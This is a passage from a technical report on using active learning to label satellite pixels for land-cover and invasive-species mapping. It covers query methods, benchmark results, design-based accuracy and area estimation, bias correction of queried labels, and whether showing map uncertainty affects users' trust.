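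Lüth and colleagues retrained the network from scratch in every round instead of continuing to train the last round's network on the enlarged set, because earlier work had found that continued training gives less accurate models. They also found that longer training improves the choice of queries. To separate this from the ordinary benefit of longer training, they trained two sets of models for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), one on labels that 500-epoch models had chosen and the other on labels that 200-epoch models had chosen. The first set scored higher in every comparison, by 0.2 to 2.3 points on the Dice score. An analyst who trains only briefly before picking the next queries may therefore choose less useful ones.

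The log should hold, for every query, the round, the model's probabilities before labelling, the reason for the query (uncertain or random), the answer, the annotator and the minutes taken. These entries let the analyst calculate the enrichment ratio that Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, used to study their queries:

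enrichment of a class = its share of the queries ÷ its share of the unlabelled pool

If wattle makes up 8% of the queries and 2% of the pool, its enrichment is 4. Bou Dagher and colleagues knew the true class of every image in their pool, but the agency has to estimate wattle's share of the pool from random labels or from its own map.

### One round in sits

The R package sits has functions for most of a round. With a model already trained, the steps are:

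1. `sits_classify()` applies the model to the satellite time series and writes a probability cube, which holds one probability per class for every pixel.
2. `sits_smooth()` adjusts each pixel's probabilities using those of its neighbours, which removes isolated oddities.
3. `sits_uncertainty()` turns the probabilities into one score per pixel. The analyst can choose least confidence (the default), margin, ratio or entropy.
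4. `sits_uncertainty_sampling()` returns the coordinates of the most uncertain points. Its settings are the number of points, the lowest acceptable score and the width of a window that may contain only one point.
5. The analyst opens the points in mapping software such as QGIS and labels each one.
6. `sits_get_data()` fetches the time series for the new points, and `sits_train()` fits a new model to the old and new samples together.

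The package rescales its scores so that 1 means most uncertain. Its margin score is one minus the plain margin, so the slope pixel, with pine at 0.48 and gum at 0.41, scores 0.93 instead of 0.07. The ratio score divides the second-highest probability by the highest, which gives 0.85. Analysts who move between tools need to check whether a high score means more or less uncertainty in each one.

In the Rondônia example, the window was 200 m wide (ten pixels at 20 m resolution). After the new wetland labels were added, a second uncertainty map showed that the remaining high scores lay on low ground that is under water in some months and bare in others. Those places would be the natural queries for another round. The second map can't show that the classification became more accurate, because uncertainty scores can also fall for pixels that the model classifies wrongly.

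The sampling function returns only uncertain points. An analyst who also wants random ones has to draw them separately.

### Why a project can't test its own method

To find the best of eight selection methods for this catchment, the agency would have to let each method choose its own 500 pixels. The comparison could take up to 4,000 labels, just to decide how to choose 500. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox: a project that compares methods on its own data uses more labels than the best method could save. The project has to pick a method from other people's benchmarks instead, then watch for signs that the method is failing.

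In each round of 100, the agency could choose 75 pixels by uncertainty and draw 25 at random from the whole area it needs to map. The random pixels also go into the training set, and they cover places where the model is confidently wrong.

The first check uses only the log. Before each retraining, the analyst compares the model's predictions with the new labels. Suppose that after four rounds the model had been wrong at 105 of the 300 uncertain pixels (35%) and at 15 of the 100 random ones (15%). Selecting by uncertainty would then be finding errors at a higher rate than random selection. If the two rates were equal, it would add work without finding more errors.

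Finding errors doesn't guarantee a better model, so a second check compares training sets. The analyst trains one model on the first 100 labels plus the 100 random ones, and another on the first 100 plus 100 drawn at random from the 300 uncertain ones. Both models then classify the separate sample that the agency needs anyway to measure the map's accuracy. Suppose that sample has 400 pixels and exactly one model is right at 40 of them, the "uncertain" model at 26 and the "random" model at 14. The "uncertain" model is ahead by 12 pixels, or three percentage points, with a standard error of about √40, or six pixels. Even this gain is barely distinguishable from luck.

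This control therefore can't rank two good methods or confirm a one-point gain. It can detect a loop that does clearly worse than random selection, which is the more serious mistake. Repeating the random draw and the training several times would reduce the noise.

### When to stop

The sits chapter advises stopping when accuracy is satisfactory, which leaves the analyst to define "satisfactory". This is easier to do honestly before the first round, when the agency could write down a target accuracy for each species, a maximum number of labels and the smallest gain from one round that would justify another.

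Overall accuracy alone can end a campaign too early. In the sky-image study, Bou Dagher and colleagues trained models to sort photographs into seven types of cloud cover, using randomly chosen labels at first:

| Labelled images | Accuracy | Average F1 score over the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 0.556 |
| 500 | 70.8% | 0.655 |
| 2,001 | 72.4% | 0.686 |
| 3,999 | 73.0% | 0.683 |
| 10,000 | 73.5% | 0.700 |

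The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its finds that are right, and the average counts rare and common classes equally. The "mixed cloud" class still had an F1 score of only about 0.4 at about 2,000 images, where someone watching only accuracy would sensibly stop. A different way of choosing labels improved that score.

The 25 random labels in each round are too few for deciding when to stop labelling. At 85% accuracy, an estimate from 25 pixels has a standard error of seven percentage points. The analyst should judge progress on the separate accuracy sample, or at least on the random labels pooled over several rounds.

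### The largest benchmark

Lüth and colleagues trained more than 7,500 networks to compare eight query methods on four datasets of scans, which covered 15 abdominal organs, kidneys with tumours and cysts, three structures of the heart, and two parts of the hippocampus, a small region of the brain. The methods selected small 3D blocks for labelling, not whole scans. Each dataset had three budgets, from 100 to 2,500 blocks, divided over five rounds, and the results were averages over four repetitions. As in most such studies, the labels came from existing outlines, not from annotators working during the experiment.

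Five of the methods used uncertainty: entropy, the disagreement score BALD and three versions with random noise added to the scores. The other three were kinds of random sampling. Most of a typical scan is background, which belongs to none of the structures of interest, so a plain random block often contains nothing to outline. The researchers therefore added two baselines that favour the foreground. The stronger one places a third of its blocks anywhere and centres the rest on a randomly chosen structure or its border. An annotator could do the same by looking through a scan for a named organ, which is quick compared with outlining it.

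Every uncertainty method beat plain random sampling, with significantly better results in more than 37% of comparisons. None reliably beat the stronger random baseline, which had the best rank of all eight methods when averaged over all rounds. After the last round, however, that baseline ranked above only plain random sampling. Uncertainty thus became more useful as the models improved, which fits the cold-start problem.

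Entropy was the best uncertainty method and the only one that beat the stronger baseline more often than it lost, though only slightly more often. It also chose the most foreground, which is what people spend most of their time outlining. To allow for this, Lüth and colleagues measured how quickly each method closed the gap to a fully trained model per foreground voxel (3D pixel). Entropy came last on that measure, while plain random sampling did well because it mostly chose empty blocks. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how many hours entropy would save, and neither did the click counts on street scenes.

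The results also differed a lot between organs. On the abdominal scans, random sampling that favoured the foreground performed best at every budget. Models trained on queries from plain random sampling or uncertainty methods sometimes missed small organs such as the adrenal glands entirely, with a Dice score of 0. On the kidney scans, uncertainty methods performed best. The foreground-favouring baselines selected too little ordinary background for labelling, so their models marked kidneys and tumours where there were none.

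The strong baseline may be less available to map-makers, because the agency doesn't know where undiscovered wattle stands are, whereas the rough location of a liver is known in advance. Rangers can point out known stands, but these may all be near roads. For unknown stands, plain random sampling is the realistic alternative, and uncertainty methods did beat that.

### A method that beat the stronger baseline

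In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, the same group (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) designed a method to address the two faults it had found, which were that queries neglected some classes and repeated each other. The method, class-stratified scheduled power predictive entropy (ClaSP PE), makes two changes to ordinary entropy.

The first change gives each class its own ranking. For class c, the score is

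class score = probability of class c × entropy

In the agency's first map, a valley pixel has an entropy of 1.14 nats, with a probability of 0.34 for gum and 0.12 for wattle. A slope pixel has an entropy of 1.04 nats, with 0.41 for gum and 0.06 for wattle. The slope pixel is the better gum query because its gum score is 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the valley pixel. For wattle, the valley pixel is the better query, scoring 0.14 to the slope pixel's 0.06. The method uses these rankings to choose 66% of each round's pixels, divided equally among the classes apart from background, and chooses the rest by entropy alone. In a round of 75 pixels, the agency would choose 16 each for possible pine, gum and wattle, and 27 for the highest entropy of any kind.

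The second change adds random noise to the logarithm of each score. The noise has a particular distribution (Gumbel), which makes the selection equivalent to a lottery in which a block's chance is proportional to

score^β, with β = 100^(t ÷ T)

where t counts the query rounds from 0 and T is the number of the last. With four query rounds, β is 1, 4.6, 21.5 and 100. In the first of these rounds, a block with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be drawn. In the second it is 25 times as likely, and by the last the lottery is practically a strict ranking. Early queries are therefore varied, when the scores are least reliable, and later ones concentrate on the hardest cases.

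Lüth and colleagues tested ClaSP PE in 24 settings, combining the four earlier datasets with three budgets and two block sizes. Its average Dice score after the last round was 72.8, compared with about 67 for entropy and 62 for plain random sampling. It was the only uncertainty method with a higher average than the foreground-favouring baselines. The gains were largest on the kidney scans. With small blocks and the largest budget, ClaSP PE scored 60.0 there, compared with 55.8 for entropy, 44.4 for plain random sampling and 42.6 for the stronger random baseline. On the heart and hippocampus scans, the differences were often within the margin of error.

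Tests of the separate parts support the diagnosis. Ranking by class improved entropy-based selection on every measure. Constant noise made better use of the labelled foreground but lowered the final accuracy. Noise that shrank over the rounds gave the best balance of the two.

The stronger random baseline still won about a fifth of its comparisons with ClaSP PE, nearly all on the abdominal scans with small budgets. A budget of 200 blocks for 15 organs leaves fewer than 14 per organ. A model that can't yet recognise an adrenal gland gives it a low probability everywhere, so the class ranking is uninformative. Training for 500 epochs instead of 200 helped, but the baseline still led by 77.1 to 73.4 with the smallest budget. With the largest budget, ClaSP PE led by 87.6 to 87.0. The agency faces the same limit where its model confidently maps wattle as gum.

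The team had developed the method on its own benchmark, so they then fixed all the settings by written rules and ran the method on four datasets they had not used before. The table shows Dice scores after the last round.

| Structures to outline | Plain random | Random favouring foreground | Entropy | ClaSP PE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and liver tumours | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
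| 16 abdominal organs | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| 42 structures of teeth and jaw | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Breast lesions | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

ClaSP PE never did significantly worse than either random baseline and did significantly better in over half of the comparisons. Its advantage over entropy is less clear, since entropy scored slightly higher on two of the four datasets. The table also shows that favouring the foreground isn't always the stronger baseline. On breast lesions it scored 13 points lower than the other random baseline, probably for the same reason as on the kidney scans.

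For a new project, Lüth and colleagues recommend at least five rounds, with 50 to 100 blocks per class in each round and blocks about the size of a typical structure. These rules come from 3D scans and one family of networks, so the idea of a quota for each class is more likely to carry over to mapping than the specific numbers.

### Where the gains come from

Results from other kinds of images suggest that much of the benefit comes from finding rare classes. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, tested this with photographs of diseased potato leaves and faulty steel sheets. They built pools of 4,300 small images in which the share showing a defect ranged from 5% to 100%, labelled up to 20% of each pool and repeated the experiment 15 times.

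When 5% of the potato images showed disease, choosing by entropy raised the F1 score for diseased pixels by 0.34 over random selection, nearly tripling it. Choosing by entropy found about three quarters of the diseased images after a fifth of the pool was labelled, while random selection would find about a fifth of them. When every image showed disease, the gain in F1 was 0.008. Core-set selection, which picks images so that every unlabelled image resembles a labelled one, did about as well as entropy. Galaxy sampling, designed for unbalanced data, did worse than random selection in half of the settings, mostly where the pool was closer to balanced.

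Combes and colleagues also varied the share of defects in the test images. When every image in the pool showed a defect but only 5% of the test images did, F1 fell to 0.40 on the leaves and 0.14 on the steel, whatever the selection method. Likewise, if the agency builds its pool only from suspected invasive stands, the model will train on too little ordinary land, and no method of selecting from that pool will fix the problem.

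Van Marrewijk and colleagues found no clear gain over random selection when they used uncertainty to choose images of crops and weeds, although background made up 98.5% of the pixels in one dataset and 89.8% in the other. They compared BALD, a noisy version of it and random selection, adding ten images per round up to 90. The noisy version was usually ahead of random selection, but the differences were within the variation among three repetitions. In the sugar beet dataset, whose photographs came from a single field, almost any image was as useful as another, and training on 40 gave an mIoU of about 0.80, against 0.87 for all 9,287.

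The imbalance also differed from that in the potato pools, where Combes and colleagues' rare class was missing from most images and a good rule could skip those images. Here, weeds are rare within each photograph, so a rule that picks whole photographs can't skip the soil between the plants. Van Marrewijk and colleagues suspect that the soil also dominated the uncertainty scores, and suggest adding up only the most uncertain pixels in each image. An agency that queries single pixels avoids this problem.

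Redundancy, the other explanation they give, was the subject of the 2023 guidance on semantic segmentation. Mittal and colleagues compared varied photographs with frames from driving videos, where one frame is much like the next. Rules that score each image separately picked clusters of near-identical frames, a failure known as mode collapse. Their advice was:

| | Small labelling budget | Large labelling budget |
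|---|---|---|
| Varied images | Random selection | Uncertainty |
| Repetitive images | Core-set | Core-set, plus training on the unlabelled images |

In their most realistic test, they chose 3,000 of about 40,000 video frames. Random selection gave an mIoU of 56.1, evenly spaced frames 57.8, entropy 60.2 and core-set 60.3. Entropy and core-set both clearly beat random selection, by about the same amount. Neighbouring satellite pixels are repetitive like video frames, which supports combining uncertainty with spacing or clustering on a map.

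### Whether pretrained features leave less to gain

A model that has already learned useful features from other images needs fewer labels, so a selection method may have fewer to save. The sky-image results are consistent with this. Bou Dagher and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small classifier on top. With 40% of the labels, accuracy was 73.0% with random selection and 73.3% with least-confidence selection. Training on all the labels gave only 73.5%, so no selection method could have gained much at 40%. At 3% and 5% of the labels, selection by uncertainty was about one point worse than random.

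The rare class, mixed cloud, was an exception. It had only 348 of the 10,000 training images, and with 40% of the labels, uncertainty selection raised its F1 score from 0.38 to 0.51. The comparison may also understate the gains elsewhere, because the random baseline used the true labels to balance its classes, which a real project can't do before labelling, and the active learning model continued from its previous round instead of starting afresh.

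*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Active Learning for Image Classification and Semantic Segmentation* (Mittal, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the segmentation guidance, found a similar pattern when models also learned from unlabelled images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, random selection with this training outperformed active learning without it. Once every method used it, the advantage over random selection became negligible. These results are for whole-image classification. In segmentation, the earlier paper found that the same kind of training helped core-set selection on repetitive images, while uncertainty rules often gained nothing from it or got worse.

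Pretraining can also improve the uncertainty scores. Before van Marrewijk and colleagues pretrained their model on other beet fields, BALD gave images from a new field about the same uncertainty as images from those other fields. After pretraining, images from the new field scored higher, as they should. The pretrained model was more accurate with every selection method, but active learning still gave no significant gain.

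Pretraining therefore probably shrinks the average gain more than the gain on rare classes. The agency could start the new catchment with the model from the old one, which would help whatever it does next. It could then reserve uncertainty selection mainly for wattle and for terrain missing from the old model's training data. Nobody has yet run the nnActive benchmark with pretrained models, which Lüth and colleagues list as future work.

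### Signs that a loop is failing

- The queries look alike. If 40 of a round's 75 uncertain pixels lie in the same few stands, the analyst should make the rounds smaller, space the queries further apart or add noise to the scores.
- A class vanishes. Wattle may disappear from the queries for two rounds, or its area on the map may shrink towards zero. A fixed quota for each class helps if the model still recognises some wattle. Otherwise someone has to find new stands by other means.
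- The model is wrong as often at random pixels as at uncertain ones. The scores are then not finding errors, and the analyst should try another formula or an ensemble.
- The model trained on uncertain labels is no better than the one trained on random labels after several rounds. The agency should switch to random selection with a quota for each class, which takes less computing and did well in the medical tests.
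- Annotators answer "can't tell" more and more often. The queries have probably moved to pixels that the photographs can't settle, which belong on the field crew's list or nowhere.
- Accuracy changes more between two training runs on the same labels than between two rounds. The analyst can't judge the loop until the test sample is larger or each score is an average over several runs.

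## Measuring map accuracy and area with a separate sample

After its labelling rounds in the new catchment, the agency has 500 labels, most of them from places where the model was unsure. Reusing them to check the map would give the wrong accuracy, because difficult pixels make up a much larger share of the labels than of the land.

### Why the queried labels give the wrong figure

Suppose the analyst sets a threshold that flags 20% of the map, and the map is right at 60% of the flagged pixels and 95% of the others. (The numbers are invented.) Its true accuracy is

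0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.12 + 0.76 = 0.88

Now suppose that 160 of 200 test pixels are flagged and 40 are not. The map is right at 96 of the flagged pixels and 38 of the unflagged ones, so it scores 134 out of 200, or 67%.

Weighting each group by its share of the map fixes this. Flagged pixels make up 80% of the test set but 20% of the map, so each flagged pixel counts as 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 of a pixel. Each of the others counts as 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 pixels. The weighted number of correct pixels is 96 × 0.25 + 38 × 4 = 176 out of 200, which is 88% again.

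This works only if the 160 pixels are a random draw from all flagged pixels. Uncertainty queries usually select the most uncertain pixels instead. If the map is right at only 45% of those, the weighted figure is 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.76 = 85%, and you can't tell from the labels that this is too low. The model has also trained on these labels, and models usually do better on their training data than on new pixels, which raises the figure by an unknown amount.

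Averaging the model's confidence over the whole map doesn't solve the problem either. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of an international committee of satellite agencies, does not accept an algorithm's own uncertainty as an accuracy assessment, because calculating it involves no comparison with independent labels. The guidance recommends setting aside at least 30% of a mapping budget for testing.

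### Using uncertainty to place the test points

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, *Remote Sensing of Environment*, 2014) recommends a probability sample. Every pixel on the map must have some chance of selection, and the analyst must know that chance for every pixel in the sample. Taking the 200 pixels with the highest uncertainty scores fails the first condition, because all other pixels have no chance of selection.

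The analyst can still use the uncertainty scores to divide the map into flagged and unflagged groups, called strata, and then draw random pixels from each. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that strata taken from the map under test affect only the precision of the result and don't bias it. The same reasoning applies to strata made from an uncertainty map.

The remaining choice is how many points to put in each stratum. If W is a stratum's share of the map, p its accuracy and n its number of test points, the variance of the estimated accuracy is the sum over the strata of

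W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

For a fixed total number of points, this sum is smallest when n is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. For the flagged stratum, the product is 0.20 × √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.098. For the rest, it is 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.174. The flagged stratum should therefore get 0.098 ÷ (0.098 + 0.174) = 36% of the points, although it covers 20% of the map.

The table shows what this saves if the agency has 400 test points.

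| Choice of test points | Flagged | Not flagged | Standard error of accuracy | Points needed to match 400 simple random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 80 | about 320 | 1.6 points | 400 |
| Strata, in proportion to area | 80 | 320 | 1.5 points | 326 |
| Strata, 36% flagged | 144 | 256 | 1.4 points | 281 |
| Strata, 80% flagged | 320 | 80 | 2.0 points | about 620 |

The best allocation saves 119 labels, or 30%. Putting 80% of the points in the flagged stratum is worse than ignoring the uncertainty map, even with correct weights, because it leaves only 80 points for the other four fifths of the land.

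The analyst has to guess the two accuracies before collecting any test labels, perhaps from the log of earlier rounds. A bad guess reduces precision only slightly and leaves the estimate unbiased. If the map were 88% correct in both strata, for example, the 36% allocation would give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 1.6. If the agency draws a simple random sample instead, it can apply the area weights afterwards and get about the precision shown in the second row.

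The test labels must stay out of the training set. The analyst can then reuse them to test next season's map, keeping the original strata and weights, as long as the land has not changed. Tyukavina and colleagues see no need to keep test points away from training points if the two sets were collected independently. Excluding a buffer around every training point would make the result valid only for the land outside the buffers.

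A crew can group its test visits to reduce travel, but Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study in which a 10 by 10 km block gave no more information than 25 random points. They also ask for a record of every sampled place that nobody could reach, because the estimate doesn't cover those places.

### Accuracy and area of a single class

Suppose the map shows wattle on 2 of the catchment's 100 square kilometres. The analyst draws 100 test points from the mapped wattle and 300 from everything else, and finds wattle at 80 of the first and 3 of the second. The estimated share of wattle is

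0.02 × 80/100 + 0.98 × 3/300 = 0.0160 + 0.0098 = 0.0258

The estimated area is 2.6 km², about 30% more than the map shows. Its standard error is 0.57 km², which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.7 km². Olofsson and colleagues call this approach design-based because the estimate and its standard error follow from how the analyst drew the sample and don't require the model to be right.

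The same points give three accuracy figures. User's accuracy, the share of mapped wattle that is really wattle, is 80%. Producer's accuracy, the share of real wattle that the map shows, is 0.0160 ÷ 0.0258 = 62%. Overall accuracy is 98.6%, even though the map misses more than a third of the wattle, the species the agency most wants to find.

Three test points account for 38% of the area estimate, since each represents a third of a square kilometre. Splitting the land outside the mapped wattle into flagged and unflagged strata would let the analyst put more points where missed wattle is likely. It would not help with wattle stands that the model confidently maps as gum, because they would stay in the large unflagged stratum.

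Olofsson and colleagues use a larger invented example, a map of forest change that shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation. They allocate 75 of 641 test points to each of the two rare change classes and divide the rest among the other classes in proportion to their area. From this sample, they estimate 21,158 hectares of deforestation, give or take 6,158. For real projects, they suggest 50 to 100 points per rare class. No single allocation is best for every purpose. The 36% rule minimises the error of overall accuracy, so a different allocation may be better if the area of wattle matters more.

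### Combining the whole map with a few true labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's predictions everywhere and uses a small random set of true labels to correct them:

estimate = average prediction over the whole map + average of (true label − prediction) over the labelled points

Suppose the map shows pine on 18% of the catchment. At 400 random test points, the map shows pine at 75 and people find it at 87. The map misses pine at 22 points and wrongly shows it at 10, so the correction is 12 ÷ 400 = 3 percentage points. Adding this to the mapped 18% gives an estimate of 21%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 400 labels alone would give 21.8% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and reducing that to 1.4 would take about 860 labels.

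For a simple class map, prediction-powered inference improves little on the design-based method. Weighting the same 400 points by the mapped areas of pine and other land gives an estimate of 21.2%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) cites work connecting the newer method to difference estimation, a technique from survey statistics. Prediction-powered inference may gain more when it uses the model's probabilities, which a class map doesn't include.

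*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tests its method on deforestation in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. Showing that some forest had been lost took 21 true labels with the method and 35 without it. Treating the satellite predictions as true gave a narrow confidence interval that missed the real rate of loss.

### Correcting labels that already exist

The agency may still want to get something out of its 500 queried labels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that weights can remove the selection bias if chance plays a part in every query and the software records the probabilities. Their preferred weight for a labelled pixel is

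weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

N is the number of pixels in the pool, M the total number of labels, m the pixel's place in the order of labelling, and q its probability of being picked at that step. If every remaining pixel is equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. When the labels are a tiny fraction of the pool, a pixel with twice that equal probability gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with a quarter of it gets about 4.

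Software that always picks the pixel with the highest score gives every other pixel zero probability of being chosen, so the correction fails. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time. Suppose the agency's software does this for 25% of queries and picks the highest-scoring pixel for the other 75%. With a million pixels, the randomly drawn pixels get weights of about 4 and the highest-scoring ones get weights close to 0, so the corrected accuracy depends almost entirely on the random pixels. The software would make better use of the uncertain pixels if they were only several times more likely to be drawn than the others.

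These weights don't solve the other problem, that the model has trained on the labels. The proofs assume a model chosen independently of the data, so the corrected labels could fairly test a different model but not the one trained on them.

The weights can also be applied during training. Farquhar and colleagues found that this improved simple models such as linear regression, but often did not help neural networks or made them worse, because a bias towards informative examples can help a flexible model that has little data. An agency that trains a neural network can therefore leave its queried labels unweighted in training.

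### When nobody knows the selection probabilities

Old surveys rarely include selection probabilities. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, estimates them for crop maps by training a second model to distinguish labelled places from random places in the region. If this model gives a labelled place a probability q of belonging to the labelled set, that place gets a weight of (1 − q) ÷ q. A typical roadside field with q = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and an unusual hill field with q = 0.2 gets 4. Prediction-powered inference then uses the weighted labels to correct the map's predictions across the region.

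Zaytar and colleagues ran the test in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every parcel, so they knew the true score. They simulated six habits of survey teams, drawing 1,000 labels each time, and scored the maps by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes. Favouring large parcels, low ground, gentle slopes or a single pilot area made ordinary cross-validation overestimate macro-F1 by 0.10 or more in at least one region, and by 0.20 at worst. Favouring parcels near roads or villages made almost no difference.

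Cross-validation overstated the score by up to 0.18 under the worst habit in each region, even when it held back whole blocks 5 km wide, because the held-back labels came from the same favoured parcels. The weighted method cut the largest average error to 0.07. Weighting the labels without the prediction step did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from the weights. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in only 89% of runs.

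Zaytar and colleagues then applied the method to labels from Kenya, collected with helmet cameras by people travelling by road. The estimated score fell from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. All the non-crop labels lay on roads, although trees covered 44% of the region. The correction gave nearly all its weight to a few labels, so the 2,478 labels carried about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. The result is a strong reason to doubt the 0.93, but a poor estimate of the true score. Weighting also cannot correct for land types that have no labels. The researchers had expected large gaps in the European regions.

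### Counting the test labels in the budget

Wildlife monitoring has the same problem with recordings and photographs. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies, mostly of sound recorders and automatic cameras. Only seven reported labelling savings against a random baseline in a form the review could average, with a mean of 64% and a maximum of 89%. McEwen and colleagues call a missing baseline a critical flaw in a benchmark. Some reported savings of more than 99% may mostly reflect pools of near-identical pictures, where a small random sample would also have been enough.

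Most of the studies simulated the annotator with existing labels, and almost none counted the test labels. Including them makes the percentage reduction in labelling smaller. Suppose random selection needs 500 training labels and active learning needs 180, which is 64% fewer. If the map needs 400 test labels either way, the total falls from 900 to 580, a reduction of 36%.

McEwen and colleagues accept that weights like Farquhar's can work in theory but call them "fragile" in practice, because many query rules involve no chance, pixels chosen in one batch affect each other's selection, and some weights become extreme. They recommend an independently drawn, representative test set that counts towards the budget. They also recommend storing the selection method with the labels, because a later project may reuse the data without knowing how the pixels were chosen.

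Ecological conclusions should rest on error rates for the sites, seasons and species concerned. A model's detection errors carry over into estimates of how many animals live in a place, and a single overall accuracy can't show whether those errors differ between places. To report that wattle had spread since last year, the agency would likewise need an area estimate with an interval for each year, not just the difference between two maps.

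### A cropland map tested against its own training labels

Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, used a separate random sample to assess a map of cultivated land in Maine, USA. They made the map by training a random forest on AlphaEarth, a Google product that summarises a year of satellite observations in 64 numbers per 10 m pixel. The training labels came from the Cropland Data Layer, a national map that is itself the output of a classifier.

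To find out which map was better, they drew 385 random points in a block of 11.2 by 9 km. The number comes from the standard formula for a margin of five percentage points, with the cautious assumption that accuracy is 50%:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

Two people labelled every point from sharp imagery without seeing the national map's label. They agreed on 351 points (91.2%). For 28 of the other 34, the researchers used the label given with more confidence. The two people settled the last six together, using images from several years.

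The new map matched these labels at 95.3% of points and the national map at 91.7%. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the new map was right at 22 of the 30 points where only one map was right. If the maps were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.6% of the time. These 30 points were also used to compare the agency's two training sets.

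A model can be more accurate than its training labels when the label errors are scattered. A wrongly labelled forest pixel still looks like forest in the satellite data, and the model learns the general pattern from millions of other pixels. But it would learn a consistent error, like the old survey's gum stands labelled as pine. Mughees and colleagues say their data can't distinguish scattered errors from consistent ones.

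The study also tested how many labelled pixels the model needed. Training on 60,000 pixels, half of them cultivated, gave 92.5% accuracy on separate test areas, compared with 93.8% for all 8.6 million. With the smaller set, the model correctly mapped about 93% of cultivated land, compared with 86% for the full set. But the labels came from an existing map, where nine neighbouring pixels often share one label, so the comparison doesn't show how many labels people would have to collect from scratch. The pixels also weren't chosen by uncertainty.

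The researchers compared the two maps on only one block in one year, and they picked that block because it had an unusually large share of farmland for Maine. Only 61 of the 385 points were cultivated, and nobody visited them. The two interpreters were the paper's first two authors, but Tyukavina and colleagues advise using people who did not make the map.

Mughees and colleagues did not stratify their sample because they thought that dividing it by the national map's classes would make the test depend on the labels being tested. The reasoning of Tyukavina and colleagues implies that stratifying would not have biased the result, and it would have allowed more points on cultivated land, where the national map made most of its mistakes.

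## Whether showing uncertainty raises trust and adoption

The water agency now has a land-cover map, a tested accuracy figure and an uncertainty map. It must decide whether to show its rangers and clearing teams the uncertainty map too. Seeing it might help them use the land-cover map well, or might put them off using it.

Singh and colleagues expect it to help. They predict that people and models working together on flagged pixels will bring "enhanced trust, increased adoption rates, and overall improved operational efficiency". The argument has four steps:

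1. Flagged pixels show users where the map is weak.
2. Users rely on the map less in those places.
3. Experts visit or relabel them, and the next map is better.
4. Users trust the better map more, and more organisations adopt it.

The agency can test the first and third steps with labels. The other two are claims about people, and the three works that Singh and colleagues cite for their prediction give these claims little support. Dvijotham and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of readings on past medical cases, and Kamar reported figures on volunteers' effort in classifying galaxies. Neither measured trust or adoption. The third, by Wang and colleagues (2020), is a six-page conference contribution on designing AI systems that work with people.

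When warning against over-reliance, Singh and colleagues cite one experiment on people, in which Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked participants to forecast college admissions with a model's help. According to the summary in *Guided By AI* (2024), a suitable display of uncertainty helped people use the predictions appropriately when the model's uncertainty was low, but had no significant effect on trust when that uncertainty was high. This is weak support for the second step of the argument, which depends on people responding to high uncertainty.

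### Trust, warranted reliance and adoption

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) sets out a distinction from human-factors research between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "appropriate reliance" as accepting a model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Adoption is an organisation's decision to use the map in its regular work.

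How often people rely on a map doesn't show whether they are right to. Suppose a map is correct at 80 of 100 pixels, and two rangers each accept its label at 80 pixels. The first accepts 76 correct labels and rejects 16 wrong ones, so 92 decisions are appropriate. The second accepts 64 correct labels and rejects 4 wrong ones, so only 68 are.

People can also rely on something they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, students described AI as bad at mathematics but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using a decision aid in their daily work, trust scores had no significant effect on reliance. An agency might likewise adopt a free national map it distrusts because it has no other.

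| Claim | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | Users' ratings of the map | The same map with and without uncertainty |
| Reliance becomes more warranted | Correct labels accepted and wrong labels rejected | The same two maps, at pixels whose true class is known |
| Adoption rises | Whether organisations still use the map a year later, and for which decisions | Similar organisations, with and without the uncertainty map |

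### Trust in maps that show uncertainty

The most direct test of whether showing uncertainty raises trust found that it lowered trust. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 people in the United States six maps of the country, on topics such as housing and crime. One group saw sharp circles sized by each state's value, while the other saw circles that were fuzzier where the value was less certain. Participants rated how well 12 adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", described each map.

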